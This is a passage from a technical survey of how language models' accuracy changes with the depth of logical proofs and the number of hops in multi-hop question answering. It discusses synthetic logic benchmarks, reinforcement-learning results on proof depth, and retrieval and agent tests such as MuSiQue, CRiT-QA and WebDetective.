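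Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that the models are in effect giving up and defaulting to "no". Part of the bias could also arise when models do search for a proof. Overlooking any one needed fact makes a provable statement look unprovable, but an unprovable statement looks provable only if the model misses the one gap. A model that overlooked one statement in a thousand at random would get through a proof with 5,604 statements without a miss only 0.4% of the time, so it would reject almost every provable statement at depth 22 even if it always searched for a proof.

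The models' written reasoning is consistent with this kind of oversight. GPT-5.5's summaries of its failures start the proof correctly but then report as missing a fact that the program contains. Juran and colleagues found the same in gpt-oss-120b. Nearly all its errors were "neutral" answers, and in every error they traced by hand, the supposedly missing premise was in the text. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with equalities, models showed a similar lean towards "no" when they answered without reasoning.

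But the models don't seem to search the whole proof either, judging by how little they write. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini averaged fewer than 20,000 tokens at every depth. At depth 22, that is fewer than four tokens per statement, too few to write each one down. At depth 10, 20,000 tokens would allow 87 per statement.

The two Qwen3.5 models fail differently from the others, often using up their output limit of about 82,000 tokens before they give an answer. This happens even at depth 10, where the prompt has only about 2,500 tokens. The limit allows roughly 360 tokens per statement at that depth, so the problem is inefficient reasoning, not lack of space. At depth 22 the limit could be a constraint. Most models could write 64,000 tokens, hardly more than the length of the prompt, so a model that wrote out every rule and fact once would have almost nothing left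 for reasoning. Al-Negheimish and colleagues concede that a larger limit might raise the scores on deep proofs.

An output limit alone can cause a decline in accuracy. Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, found that GPT-4o scored 44% on five-step problems with one invented logical operation when limited to 256 output tokens, and 100% when limited to 2,048.

**Right answers for wrong reasons.** At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly called 84 of the 100 unprovable statements unprovable. Its explanations were as follows:

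| Explanation | Answers |
|---|---|
| Named the fact that was really missing | 34 |
| Blamed something that the program does prove | 21 |
| Gave a vague or incomplete argument | 15 |
| Gave no reasoning | 14 |

Only the 21 answers in the second row definitely rest on a mistake. OpenAI releases only a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning, so the model may have found the missing fact in some of the last 29 cases without it appearing in the summary. GPT-5.5 itself sorted the explanations, and Al-Negheimish and colleagues checked a tenth of them by hand. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's full reasoning is public, so it gives firmer evidence. Only about ten of its 91 correct rejections (11%) mention the missing fact. The model would probably have rejected the other statements even if they had been provable.

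### A dip at depth 7 that disappears at depth 8

Accuracy doesn't always fall steadily with length. In April 2026, Rao and colleagues tested five models on chains of one to ten logical operations. The prompt defines the operation with a table and gives each variable a value. One operation, ZENT, is "exclusive or" (XOR) under an invented name, so it is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. If A is true, B is false and C is true, then A ZENT B is true, and applying ZENT to that result and C gives the final answer, false.

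There were 50 problems for each of nine operations at each depth. These are the accuracies (%) of Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025:

| Operations | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four familiar ones (AND, OR, XOR, IF-THEN) | 97.5 | 99.5 | 96.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| Four less common ones with invented names | 98.5 | 94.5 | 93.5 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| ZENT | 96 | 96 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
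| All nine | 97.8 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 99.3 |

In all 31 mistakes at depth 7, Claude worked through the seven operations correctly and reached "true", but then answered "false". When Rao and colleagues showed it the same steps in a new conversation and asked for the last value, it gave the right one all 31 times. With a prompt that made it explicitly look up each row of the table, it made no errors in 300 problems.

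The dip at depth 7 recurred in a second set of problems, where Claude made 34 mistakes in 300, again always answering "false" when the answer was "true". Rao and colleagues suggest that seven steps may be where a chain first becomes too long for Claude to read off the answer reliably, and that Claude may work more cautiously from eight steps on. They haven't tested this explanation, and it doesn't account for why Claude got every XOR chain right at depth 7 but only 80% of the ZENT chains, even though the two operations have identical truth tables. They conclude that an unfamiliar name makes no difference by itself, but that conclusion is based on results at depth 5.

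The dip at depth 7 is also less unusual than it looks, since Claude's accuracy over all nine operations was about as low at depth 3 (93.3%).

GPT-4o had a much larger dip at depth 2, with a clearer cause. The prompt instructed models to answer with only "true" or "false". On an operation called TARN, which is true only when both inputs are false, GPT-4o wrote about five tokens at depth 2 and scored 36%. At depth 3 it did not follow the instruction, wrote 321 tokens on average and scored 98%. When prompted instead to write out the steps at depth 2, it scored 100%. The longer chain was easier for GPT-4o because it led the model to write out its work.

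## Training on synthetic chains and what carries over

Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy falls to near chance on PROLONG's proofs of depth 22, but that result covers only one model after one course of training. If training on such proofs shifts the depth at which accuracy collapses, the collapse isn't a fixed limit of this type of network. Wang and colleagues built their logic test, ScaleLogic, to measure how far training shifts that depth and how much training is needed.

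### Four proofs, three of them broken

ScaleLogic's program builds each proof backwards from its conclusion. It might start with "Alice is a mammal", add the rule "If Alice has fur, then Alice is a mammal", then add a rule whose conclusion is that Alice has fur, and continue until the longest branch has the required depth. The statements at the ends of the branches become facts in the prompt.

The program builds four such proofs and leaves one intact. In each of the other three, it picks one fact or rule at random and either deletes it or negates a statement in it, for example by changing "Alice has fur" to "Alice does not have fur". Each conclusion has only one possible proof, so one change is enough to break the proof. The break can be anywhere in it, so a model can't find the intact proof by checking only the first or last steps.

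Wang and colleagues set the depth separately from the kinds of rules. There are five levels, and each adds something to the one before:

- **If-then:** every rule has one condition.
- **And:** a rule can have two conditions.
- **Not:** facts and rules can deny a property.
- **Or:** a rule can have two possible conclusions, such as "a pet is a cat or a dog". The model has to rule one out or show that both lead to the same result.
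- **For all:** a rule can apply to anyone, and a proof can use it for more than one person.

A whole ScaleLogic problem has at most four times as many rules as the maximum depth, so at most 56 at depth 14. The median PROLONG program has 95 rules at depth 10. ScaleLogic's proofs are closer to single chains with short side branches, so solving one takes much less work than solving a PROLONG problem of the same depth.

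Wang and colleagues gave six models that had not been trained on ScaleLogic 30 problems at each depth from 4 to 32, using all the kinds of rules. Guessing gets 25%. GPT-4o was near that level by depth 8 and DeepSeek-V3.1 by depth 20. The four reasoning models stayed above chance to greater depths, but their accuracy dropped markedly beyond depth 12, although Qwen3.5-397B was still above chance at 32. With only 30 problems per depth, a model that solves 12 could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 25% to 58%, so the exact depth at which each model reaches chance is uncertain.

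### What a deeper proof costs in training

Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning. In each update, the model makes eight attempts at each of 256 problems and gets a reward only for a correct final answer. For a target depth *D*, the problems come in equal shares from depths 1 to *D*, and *T* is the number of updates the model needs to get 90% of new problems right. The new problems appear to have the same mix of depths, so accuracy at depth *D* may be below 90%.

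The cost follows a power of the depth:

*T* = *a* × *D*^γ

Doubling the depth therefore multiplies the cost by 2^γ.

| Rules allowed | Exponent γ | Cost of doubling the depth |
|---|---|---|
| If-then | 1.05 | 2.1 times |
| + and | 1.67 | 3.2 times |
| + not | 1.77 | 3.4 times |
| + or | 2.11 | 4.3 times |
| + for all | 2.60 | 6.1 times |

With if-then rules alone, the model needed 12 updates for depth 16, 27 for depth 32 and 53 for depth 64. With all rule types, it needed 98 for depth 8 and 414 for depth 14. If that curve continued, depth 28 would take about 2,500 updates, or roughly five million attempts.

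Extra words explain little of the increase in updates that the richer rules need. When Wang and colleagues added empty phrases such as "and True" and "or False" to if-then rules, the number of updates needed at depth 24 rose only from 20 to 25, whereas rules with a real second condition needed 95.

Long chains are much easier to train for if the training required grows as a power law of chain length than if it grows exponentially. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, networks that had to answer without written steps needed ten times as many training questions for each extra hop. ScaleLogic's models write out their reasoning, which probably explains much of the difference, although the networks and tasks also differ in other ways.

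The power law fits better than an exponential curve at all five levels, but the evidence covers a limited range. With all the rules, the deepest training run was only depth 14, and Wang and colleagues treat the fit as a description of the depths they tried. The exponents also depend on the range. On depths 6 to 14, the exponent for "and" is 1.47 instead of 1.67, and the exponent for "or" is 2.28 instead of 2.11, though the order of the levels stays the same. Counting updates understates how much compute deeper proofs require, because answers get longer as proofs get deeper. Doubling the depth multiplies the number of arithmetic operations by 2.7 at the simplest level and by 8.7 at the richest.

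In problems with "and", training only on the target depth gave an exponent of 2.36, and mixing all depths gave 1.70. The most efficient method, with an exponent of 1.33, was a curriculum that began with shallow problems and added deeper ones whenever the model's accuracy reached 70%. Models trained on the curriculum also began to write long reasoning earlier. *h1* (2025) reports that a similar method, which joins existing short problems into increasingly long chains, extends the length a model can handle.

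Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, found the opposite. They trained a small model on stories in which objects change hands, and it did better when problems of all difficulties were mixed from the start than when they went from easy to hard. The two results probably don't conflict, because Wang and colleagues keep the shallow problems as they add deeper ones, while Zhu and colleagues drop each group of problems when they move to the next. Zhu and colleagues attribute the worse result from easy-to-hard training partly to forgetting.

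### Beyond the training depth

Training on deeper proofs delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. When Wang and colleagues tested their models on proofs deeper than any in training, the models trained to depths 12 and 14 both fell to chance at about three times their training depth. At depth 28 the trained 4B model scored 40%, and of the six larger models without this training, only Qwen3.5-397B matched it. After allowing for guesses, the 4B model solved about one problem in five. It had practised on exactly this kind of problem, so the comparison shows how much practice helps and doesn't mean that it reasons as well as Qwen3.5-397B.

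Networks trained on short chains of family relations also lost accuracy on longer ones, and other studies with language models find that the gains from training shrink as test chains get longer than the training chains. In *Composition Collapse* (2026), training on chains of depths 2 and 4 raised accuracy by 20 points at depth 6 but only 7 at depth 8. Adding depth 6 to the training didn't help at depth 8, but adding depth 8 did.

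How much carries over also depends on the kind of reasoning. In Zhu and colleagues' stories, the gain at untrained difficulties was about 50% to 70% of the gain at trained ones for three kinds of task, including following events forwards to find who has an object. On the fourth kind, which requires working backwards to a missing event, training made the model worse at untrained difficulties.

### Better maths scores from made-up logic

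Wang and colleagues also tested whether training on invented proofs helps with ordinary problems. They gave the models eight attempts at every question in eight existing benchmarks, six of mathematics and two mainly of science, and averaged accuracy across the benchmarks. Qwen3-4B's average rose by 10.66 points, from 49.39% before training to 60.05% after training to depth 14 with all the rules. The gain was 22 points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, and 3.5 points on Minerva's set of problems. The AIME has only 30 problems but counts as much as any other benchmark, so a few problems have a large effect on the average.

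The kind of rule mattered here too. After about 100 updates, training on if-then rules had raised the average by 2.3 points, while training on all the rules had raised it by 6.3.

They checked other explanations by training the same model in different ways on problems of up to depth 8:

| Training | Accuracy on ScaleLogic | Average of the eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 49.4% |
| Reward for correct answers | 90.3% | 55.7% |
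| Reward for the right answer format | 37.4% | 49.4% |
| Random reward | 32.2% | 48.1% |
| Imitating correct proofs | 97.3% | 24.1% |

Imitation learning gave the best results on ScaleLogic but badly hurt performance on other benchmarks. Doing well on ScaleLogic therefore doesn't guarantee gains on other benchmarks, which depend on how the model learned.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the training data for the earlier Qwen2.5 series probably included some popular mathematics benchmarks, which makes gains on them unreliable. These include MATH-500, AMC and AIME, three of the eight benchmarks. The results with random rewards help with this concern. If any kind of reinforcement learning made models recall memorised answers, random rewards should have raised the scores too, but the scores did not rise.

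What the model learned may have little to do with chain length, though its answers grew from about 1,700 to 5,600 tokens during training and got shorter under the random and format rewards. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a model must count the whole numbers *k* from −500 to 500 for which log(*kx*) = 2 log(*x* + 2) has exactly one real solution. The untrained model got this wrong in all eight attempts. In the attempt they print, it found two possible values of *k*, 0 and 8, and answered 2. The trained model accounted for equations with two roots of which only one is allowed, found that every negative *k* works, and gave the correct answer, 501, in seven of eight attempts. ScaleLogic rewards this habit of looking for missed cases because three of the four candidates have a hidden gap.

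Part of the gain may also come from training restoring some of Qwen3-4B's built-in long reasoning, which Wang and colleagues had switched off before training. Another kind of synthetic problem, 3-SAT, gave most of the same benefit. After 105 updates on these puzzles, which involve making a list of either-or conditions true together, the average was 54.1%.

### Fictional people as a test

ScaleLogic's made-up words keep general knowledge out of the proofs. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) does the same for questions about people. Its program invents a population with family trees, friendships, jobs and hobbies, and writes a short encyclopedia article about each person. It generates questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching?" and finds all the correct answers with Prolog. Each test can use a new population, so no model can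 have seen the facts before.

The articles list only close relatives, so some kinship terms take several steps to resolve. A nephew is a sibling's son, so finding one takes two steps, and finding a second cousin takes five.

Gong and colleagues score the answers by F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it gave. The models, from 2024 and early 2025, were nearly perfect on the easiest questions. With all the articles in the prompt, their scores fell to around zero at about 15 steps. When a single search picked four articles before the model began, the scores were near zero from five steps on. The search uses only the question, so it can find David's article but not his friend's, because the friend's name isn't in the question.

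These are GPT-4o's F1 scores (%) over all questions, with worked examples in the prompt:

| People in the world | All articles in the prompt | One search | Repeated searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7 | 14.1 | 38.7 |
| 500 | 41.0 | 7.3 | 37.4 |
| 5,000 | too long | 7.0 | 36.9 |

A model that can search again after each step does almost as well when the world gets a hundred times larger, but it still does worse on questions with more steps. Part of that decline may come from the number of right answers, since a question that branches at every hop can have many, and each one the model misses lowers its F1 score.

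### From fictional facts to real questions

Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, used such worlds for training. They trained four small models of 0.6 to 4 billion weights, rewarding right answers to 10,000 synthetic questions, with separate runs for PhantomWiki questions of one to nine hops, arithmetic word problems of 2 to 20 operations, family-tree puzzles, and puzzles about who is lying. They then tested the models on 500 questions from each of five sets built from Wikipedia or Wikidata, with the necessary paragraphs and some irrelevant ones in the prompt.

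Scores rose on all five sets. Qwen3-0.6B gained the most, with F1 scores 56% to 131% higher after training on PhantomWiki, but it started low. Its F1 on MuSiQue, one of the five sets, was 0.14, so even a 131% gain would raise it only to 0.32.

Kabra and colleagues found that, as training went on, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B improved on new fictional questions at every number of hops and every number of arithmetic operations, including lengths longer than those in training. The facts were all new, so the models can't have improved by remembering them. On two of the real datasets, the written reasoning also contained the correct intermediate answers more and more often, although the reward depended only on the final answer.

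They also compared reinforcement learning with imitation of worked solutions, using the arithmetic problems:

| Model and test | Before | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, new arithmetic problems (accuracy) | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, HotpotQA (F1) | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, new arithmetic problems (accuracy) | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HotpotQA (F1) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

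HotpotQA asks questions about pairs of Wikipedia articles. As with ScaleLogic, imitation taught the task itself and carried over little or not at all.

Kabra and colleagues conclude that the models learned to combine knowledge as a general skill, but their control makes this less certain for Qwen3-1.7B. When they rewarded that model only for putting its answer in the right format, its HotpotQA score rose from 0.59 to 0.64, more than half of the gain from arithmetic training. Each score has a standard error of 0.02, so the difference between the two kinds of training could be chance. The evidence is much stronger for Qwen3-0.6B, which gained 0.02 from the format reward and 0.12 from arithmetic.

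Training on arithmetic word problems improved answers about Wikipedia articles, even though word problems contain no chain of people or places to follow. Whatever carried over must be broader than following links, perhaps the habit of working out each intermediate result before going on.

Kabra and colleagues found the benefit less consistent in the larger models Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, which start from higher scores, though limited memory forced them to use weaker training settings for these models. Training on real questions also worked better than training on synthetic ones, and models did best on each question set when trained on that set's own training data.

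### How far the skill reaches

Several other studies find that training on puzzles improves performance on other tasks. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), training a 7-billion-parameter model only on puzzles raised the share of very hard mathematics problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts from 16% to 36%. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) also reports that puzzle training often improves performance in mathematics.

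A model that improves on a second task may not have learned the skill that the first task was meant to teach. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), models trained on games gained 21.8% on algebra but remained poor at the games. *Reasoning Core* (2026) found that synthetic tasks a model had fully mastered helped it no more on other tasks than those it had partly learned, and that grid and board tasks were among the least useful.

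Gains also depend on the training domain and on how new problems differ from those in training. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that training on logic problems raised accuracy on a logic test to about 97%, while models trained on mathematics or science mostly levelled off at around 30%. *OMEGA* (2025) sorted new mathematics problems by how they differed from those in training. Reinforcement learning helped a lot with harder problems of a familiar type, a little with problems that combine two familiar methods, and hardly at all with problems that need a new method. Longer chains of a familiar kind belong to the first group, so transfer to them is the easiest to achieve.

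The strongest evidence against a general skill of combining facts comes from models that must combine them without written steps. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small networks from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The training text contained separate facts about everyone, but included two-hop statements, such as the birthday of someone's friend, for only some of them.

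After further training on two-hop questions, the best GPT-2-style network correctly answered 76% of new ones about people in the first group. It scored 1% for people in the second group, although it recalled 82% of the single facts about them. Karmim and colleagues tried nine ways of writing the two-hop statements, and none raised accuracy for the second group above 2%. They conclude that the networks had learned links for particular people rather than a method that works for any person.

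This is compatible with the result of Kabra and colleagues, whose models had the facts in the prompt and could write out each step. But it limits what their result means, since a model that has learned to combine facts in writing may still be unable to combine the ones it remembers. Karmim and colleagues' networks also couldn't extend their skill by a single hop, scoring about 1% on three-hop questions even for the people whose two-hop questions they could answer.

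## Hop counts in questions over real documents

Karmim and colleagues trained their networks on text in which a program had placed every fact, so they knew how many hops each question required. Nobody has that control over real documents, where one passage may cover two of the intended hops. Often a system also has to search for the documents, and a wrong answer can then mean either that it never found a fact or that it found them all but didn't combine them.

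### Shortcuts in HotpotQA and the design of MuSiQue

*Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) describes 80% of the questions in HotpotQA (2018) as bridge questions, in which a reader often has to find an entity in one passage to know which other passage holds the answer. The other 20% are also called "two-hop" questions, but they compare two things and contain no such chain.

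Many bridge questions don't need the chain either. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that reads each paragraph separately and so can't link two of them. Its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answers, was 67, about the same as the best multi-hop systems of the time. People who saw only some of the necessary paragraphs still answered over 80% of questions. According to Min and colleagues, this can happen when a question asks for a type of thing that only one entity in the text fits, or when the text states the needed facts more than once.

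In one example from *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) ask a model "In which county is Mark Dismore's birthplace located?" and give it a paragraph about Greenfield, Indiana, the seat of Hancock County. The model correctly answers "Hancock County". But when they ask where Dismore was born, it replies that the question is unanswerable, so it must have matched the word "county". DrKIT used a similar shortcut when it copied genres on MetaQA.

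*MuSiQue* (2021) tries to block such shortcuts by building its questions from single-hop ones. It can join two single-hop questions if the answer to one is a named entity that the other mentions. For example, "Where was Mark Dismore born?" can join "In which county is Greenfield?" because the answer to the first is Greenfield. This rule alone would allow the Dismore question, so *MuSiQue* also selects the combinations that seem to require connected reasoning.

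MuSiQue has questions of two to four hops, but few long ones. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) counts 1,252 two-hop, 760 three-hop and 405 four-hop questions in the development set, which researchers use for testing. Only about 6% of the training questions the paper could use had four hops. The hops also don't have to form a single chain. A question can need two separate answers before its last step, so the longest branch of a four-hop question may have only three hops.

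### More hops and more decoys

Yun and colleagues' CRiT-QA makes MuSiQue's development questions harder in two ways. A language model replaces every intermediate and final answer with an invented one and rewrites the supporting paragraphs to match. It then writes paragraphs for false chains, with a separate chain branching off the correct path at each hop. Each decoy answer has the same type as the entity it replaces, so a model asked about a county has several counties to choose from. Without the paragraphs, the two models tested got no answer exactly right, so memory doesn't help.

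These are the F1 scores by number of hops:

| Model | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.6 | 55.0 | 46.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.8 | 49.5 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o | 52.8 | 47.9 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.7 | 22.5 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.9 | 21.1 | 10.2 |

Every model does worst at four hops, but the number of decoys also increases with the number of hops. In a straight four-hop chain, a false path that branches off at the first hop adds four new facts, one that branches off at the second adds three, and so on, for up to ten decoy paragraphs alongside the four real ones. A two-hop question has up to three decoy paragraphs alongside two real ones. ImplicitHop avoids this problem by using sixteen decoy chains at every length.

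Yun and colleagues tested the effect of the decoys only across all chain lengths combined, so it is unknown how much of the drop at four hops comes from the extra decoys. Removing the decoys raised Qwen2.5-7B's share of exactly correct answers from 19.3% to 24.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 47.7% to 50.9%. (Gemini scores 44.3% with the decoys in their main results, so the effect on it may be twice as large.) The invented names lowered both models' scores more than the decoys did.

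Accuracy also declines more slowly than it would if every hop carried the same risk of error. GPT-4o gave exactly correct answers to 43.8% of two-hop questions. At a constant risk per hop, it would have answered 19% of four-hop questions correctly, but it answered 31.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well at three hops as at two. Many of the errors on two-hop questions must therefore have causes that don't repeat at every hop, such as unclear rewritten paragraphs or answers that have the right meaning but not the expected wording.

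### Four steps that a model knows separately

Omanic, by Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, contains only four-hop questions, so it can't give a curve by length. Its 967 test questions instead come with the answer to every step. One question asks which political party in the home country of the author of *Candida* was founded a certain number of years before 1968, where the number is how many three-person committees seven candidates can form:

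1. The author of *Candida* is Bernard Shaw.
2. Shaw's country is Ireland.
3. Seven candidates can form 35 different committees of three.
4. The Irish party founded 35 years before 1968, in 1933, is Fine Gael.

The models choose among four options, both for the whole question and for each step. Gu and colleagues selected the questions for which a model answered every step correctly when asked about each one separately. When the models answered these whole questions directly, their accuracy averaged about 60%, which means they solved a little under half after allowing for guesses. Written reasoning raised the score by 22 points. But it didn't help when a model got three of the four steps wrong, since it can't supply missing facts.

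The 60% is hard to interpret because two effects bias it in opposite directions. A model that doesn't know a step still picks the right option a quarter of the time, so some questions in this group include steps that the model only guessed. This makes its ability to combine facts look worse than it is. Some models also wrote out reasoning despite the instruction to answer directly, which makes their ability to combine facts silently look better than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 611 tokens on average, compared with 13 for GPT-5.4.

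Here is GPT-5.4's accuracy (%) on each step, when it receives the correct answers to the earlier ones, and on the whole question:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 85.6 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 66.1 | 49.2 |
| Written reasoning | 93.8 | 95.7 | 92.7 | 79.6 | 70.8 |

In Gu and colleagues' results, accuracy hardly changes over the first three steps and then drops sharply at the fourth. The model has the right earlier answers at that point, so earlier errors can't explain the drop. Gu and colleagues conclude that reasoning becomes more fragile at later hops, but the last step is probably a harder kind of question. In the *Candida* example, it requires a subtraction and then the founding dates of Irish parties, so it takes several steps itself.

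Errors on earlier steps add fairly little to the error rate on the last step. Averaged over models that answered directly, that rate was 28.3% when models were given the correct earlier answers and 33.0% when they had to use their own. GPT-5.4's accuracy on whole questions is also close to what its accuracy on single steps predicts. If its errors were independent and it guessed after any wrong step, it would score 56% with direct answers and 75% with written reasoning. Its measured scores were 49% and 71%.

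### Agents that look for the documents themselves

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six leading models from September 2026 as agents that search a folder of synthetic financial documents. A typical task is to decide whether a fund may buy more of a security. The agent has to find the version of the fund's mandate in force on a given date, the clause in it that limits concentration, and the fund's current value in a monthly report. None of these documents names the others.

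Each of the six models tried each of the 41 questions three times. In one condition the folder held only the documents with the answer, and in the other it also held many irrelevant ones. The table gives the models' average accuracy, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Hops in the design | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 8 | 9 | 17 | 7 |
| Needed documents only | 100% | 92% (85–96) | 84% (76–90) | 66% (55–86) |
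| Whole folder | 97% (92–100) | 80% (70–89) | 70% (67–75) | 57% (38–71) |

Accuracy falls as hops increase even when the folder holds only the needed documents, so irrelevant documents don't fully explain the decline. But with the whole folder, Claude Fable 5 did slightly better at five hops (71.4%) than at four (68.0%), and GLM-5.3 did the same with only the needed documents. These reversals mean little, because there are only seven five-hop questions and one answer changes accuracy by 14 points.

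The decline also doesn't look like a constant risk of error per hop. If it were, an average accuracy of 66% at five hops would imply about 85% at two, but the six models made no mistakes in 143 attempts at two-hop questions when given only the needed documents. The longer questions are probably harder in other ways too.

Part of the decline may come from the grading. A program marked an answer correct if it contained the expected text or a number close enough to the expected one. Sánchez found that it rejected some correct answers because of their form, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Accepting such variants would change 46 answers, on ten of the questions, from wrong to right. These are about 3% of all answers, but if most of them belong to long chains, the true decline is less steep.

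*VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on thousands of small database functions, where the output of one call often supplies the input to the next. GPT-5.5, the best model, completed 70.4% of tasks that need one call and 52.4% of those that need a chain of calls. Naik and colleagues report that every other model lost more than half its accuracy as chains grew from two calls to five.

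This steep decline is probably based on very few questions. The 869 chain questions need 2.04 calls on average, so if each needs at least two, no more than about 40 need three or more. The one-call questions also come from a separate set, so the drop from one call to two could partly reflect differences between the sets.

### Finding a fact and combining facts

Later hops on MuSiQue are hard to search for, as they were on PhantomWiki, because the question doesn't name the entities involved. In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026), the needed fact was present for 68.5% of first hops but only 18.5% of fourth hops. The paper attributes the whole decline to search. In its account, the share of hops where the system found the right passage but missed the fact in it stays near 9% at every position. (This doesn't fit the paper's own total, which puts 27.3% of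 all 6,401 hops in that category, so the split between the two causes is uncertain.)

An agent that searches repeatedly can miss a passage either because no query would make the search engine return it or because the agent never tried a query that would. The record of the search looks the same in both cases, so researchers tend to blame the search engine. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) separates the two cases by changing only the agent's behaviour and keeping the search engine and documents fixed. If the agent then finds the passage, a working query must have existed. This test shows that some failures come from the agent but doesn't measure how many.

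Zhu (2026), in *Profile-Graph Memory for LLM Agents*, separates finding from combining more directly. His test, MemHop, has 1,000 questions about small groups of friends and relatives whose lives come up in 200 chat sessions. "What instrument does Alice's roommate play?" is a two-hop question, because it needs the roommate's name and then the instrument. GPT-4o mini answers every question, but it receives different evidence in each row:

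| Evidence the model receives | 1 hop | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the needed sentences | 97.6 | 78.8 | 84.0 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| The whole conversation | 91.6 | 76.0 | 75.5 | 77.2 | 72.5 |
| Ten excerpts from a single search | 83.6 | 47.2 | 42.0 | 47.2 | 52.5 |

When the model gets only the needed sentences, accuracy rises as questions go from two hops to five. When it gets the whole conversation, accuracy stays level and then drops slightly. The gap between the two grows from 3 points at two hops to 16 at five, so most of the extra difficulty of long chains in this test comes from picking out the right sentences. With a single search, accuracy falls far more, but nearly all of the drop occurs at the second hop.

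Two-hop questions are harder than three-hop ones even with perfect evidence. Zhu hypothesizes that GPT-4o mini treats a short question like "Alice's roommate's instrument" as a simple lookup and answers "I don't know" if it has low confidence in the link, but treats a longer question as a puzzle and gives an answer.

Zhu's error counts only partly support this explanation. ProGraph, Zhu's own memory system, keeps a short written profile of each person, and its accuracy also rises from 74.8% at two hops to 81.0% at three. ProGraph declined to answer 9 of the 250 two-hop questions and 3 of the 200 three-hop ones, which explains about 2 of the 6 points. The rest comes from wrong answers. Caution does affect accuracy elsewhere. A prompt that told the model to commit to an answer raised its average with perfect evidence from 87.2% to 95.5%, though Zhu doesn't say which chain lengths gained.

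The difference in accuracy between two-hop and three-hop questions is also small enough to be due to chance. However, two-hop accuracy is 7 points below the average for all longer questions, and that gap is less likely to be chance. Other systems show the same dip at two hops, but they answered the same questions, so unclear two-hop questions would affect them all.

The small size of the groups, which have four or five people each, may also keep the long questions from getting harder. From two hops on, the answer usually concerns one of the other three or four people, so choosing one at random would be right 25% to 33% of the time if everyone has the attribute in question, such as a favourite cuisine. Mem0, a memory system that stores separate facts, did hardly better than this, scoring between 28% and 36%. A five-hop question also has to pass through five people. The ten groups have 46 people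 in total, so four of them have only four members, and their five-hop questions must visit somebody twice. Skipping the loop this creates gives a shorter route to the answer.

### When the wording gives away the path

The number of hops in Sánchez's questions is "a design label, not a proven minimum". He checked that none of the 41 questions lists its own steps, but he didn't show that each needs all its documents. Most hop counts in this field have the same limitation, because a designer can guarantee that a chain of three facts leads to the answer but can rarely rule out a shorter chain.

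Another problem, which Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Deep Search*, is that most multi-hop questions spell out the steps to the answer. To answer "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?", a system can follow the wording and find the brother, then the stepmother, then the husband. The *Jaws* question and MetaQA's questions also spell out the steps. Other tests describe the answer by its properties, such as a former footballer who now presents radio programmes, so a system only has to find someone who fits. Neither kind of question requires a system to work out which facts are relevant.

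One question in WebDetective, a test by Song and colleagues, is just "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" Wikipedia could answer this in one hop, so they remove the direct link and find the shortest remaining route, which goes from Kane to his brother Chad, to Chad's stepmother Nicole, and to her husband Graham Cornes. They also hide each name until the agent visits the page before it in the chain. The question takes three hops because they removed the direct link, just as the number of hops a question takes over a knowledge base depends on which facts the knowledge base holds.

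A language model then checks that each hop is necessary. A question passes only if the model fails to answer it from memory, answers it correctly with all the evidence, and fails when any one piece is missing. People reviewed about 450 questions that passed and kept 200, most of which have two or three hops.

None of the 25 models, mostly from 2025, answered more than 56% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 had found or could recall every necessary fact for 79% of the questions but answered only 50.5% correctly, so on at least 28% it had all the facts and still failed. Song and colleagues reran such cases with only the useful pages that the model had found. GPT-5 then answered correctly almost twice as often as it failed, so the other material from its search had caused many of the original failures. Across all models, however, failures outnumbered correct answers even with only the useful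 pages.

Some of these failures may be reasonable. The husband of a brother's stepmother is not necessarily one's father, because the brothers could be half-brothers with different fathers. A model might have all three facts about the Cornes family and still reasonably be uncertain who the father is. This uncertainty disappears when the question states the path, because it then asks for the husband rather than the father.

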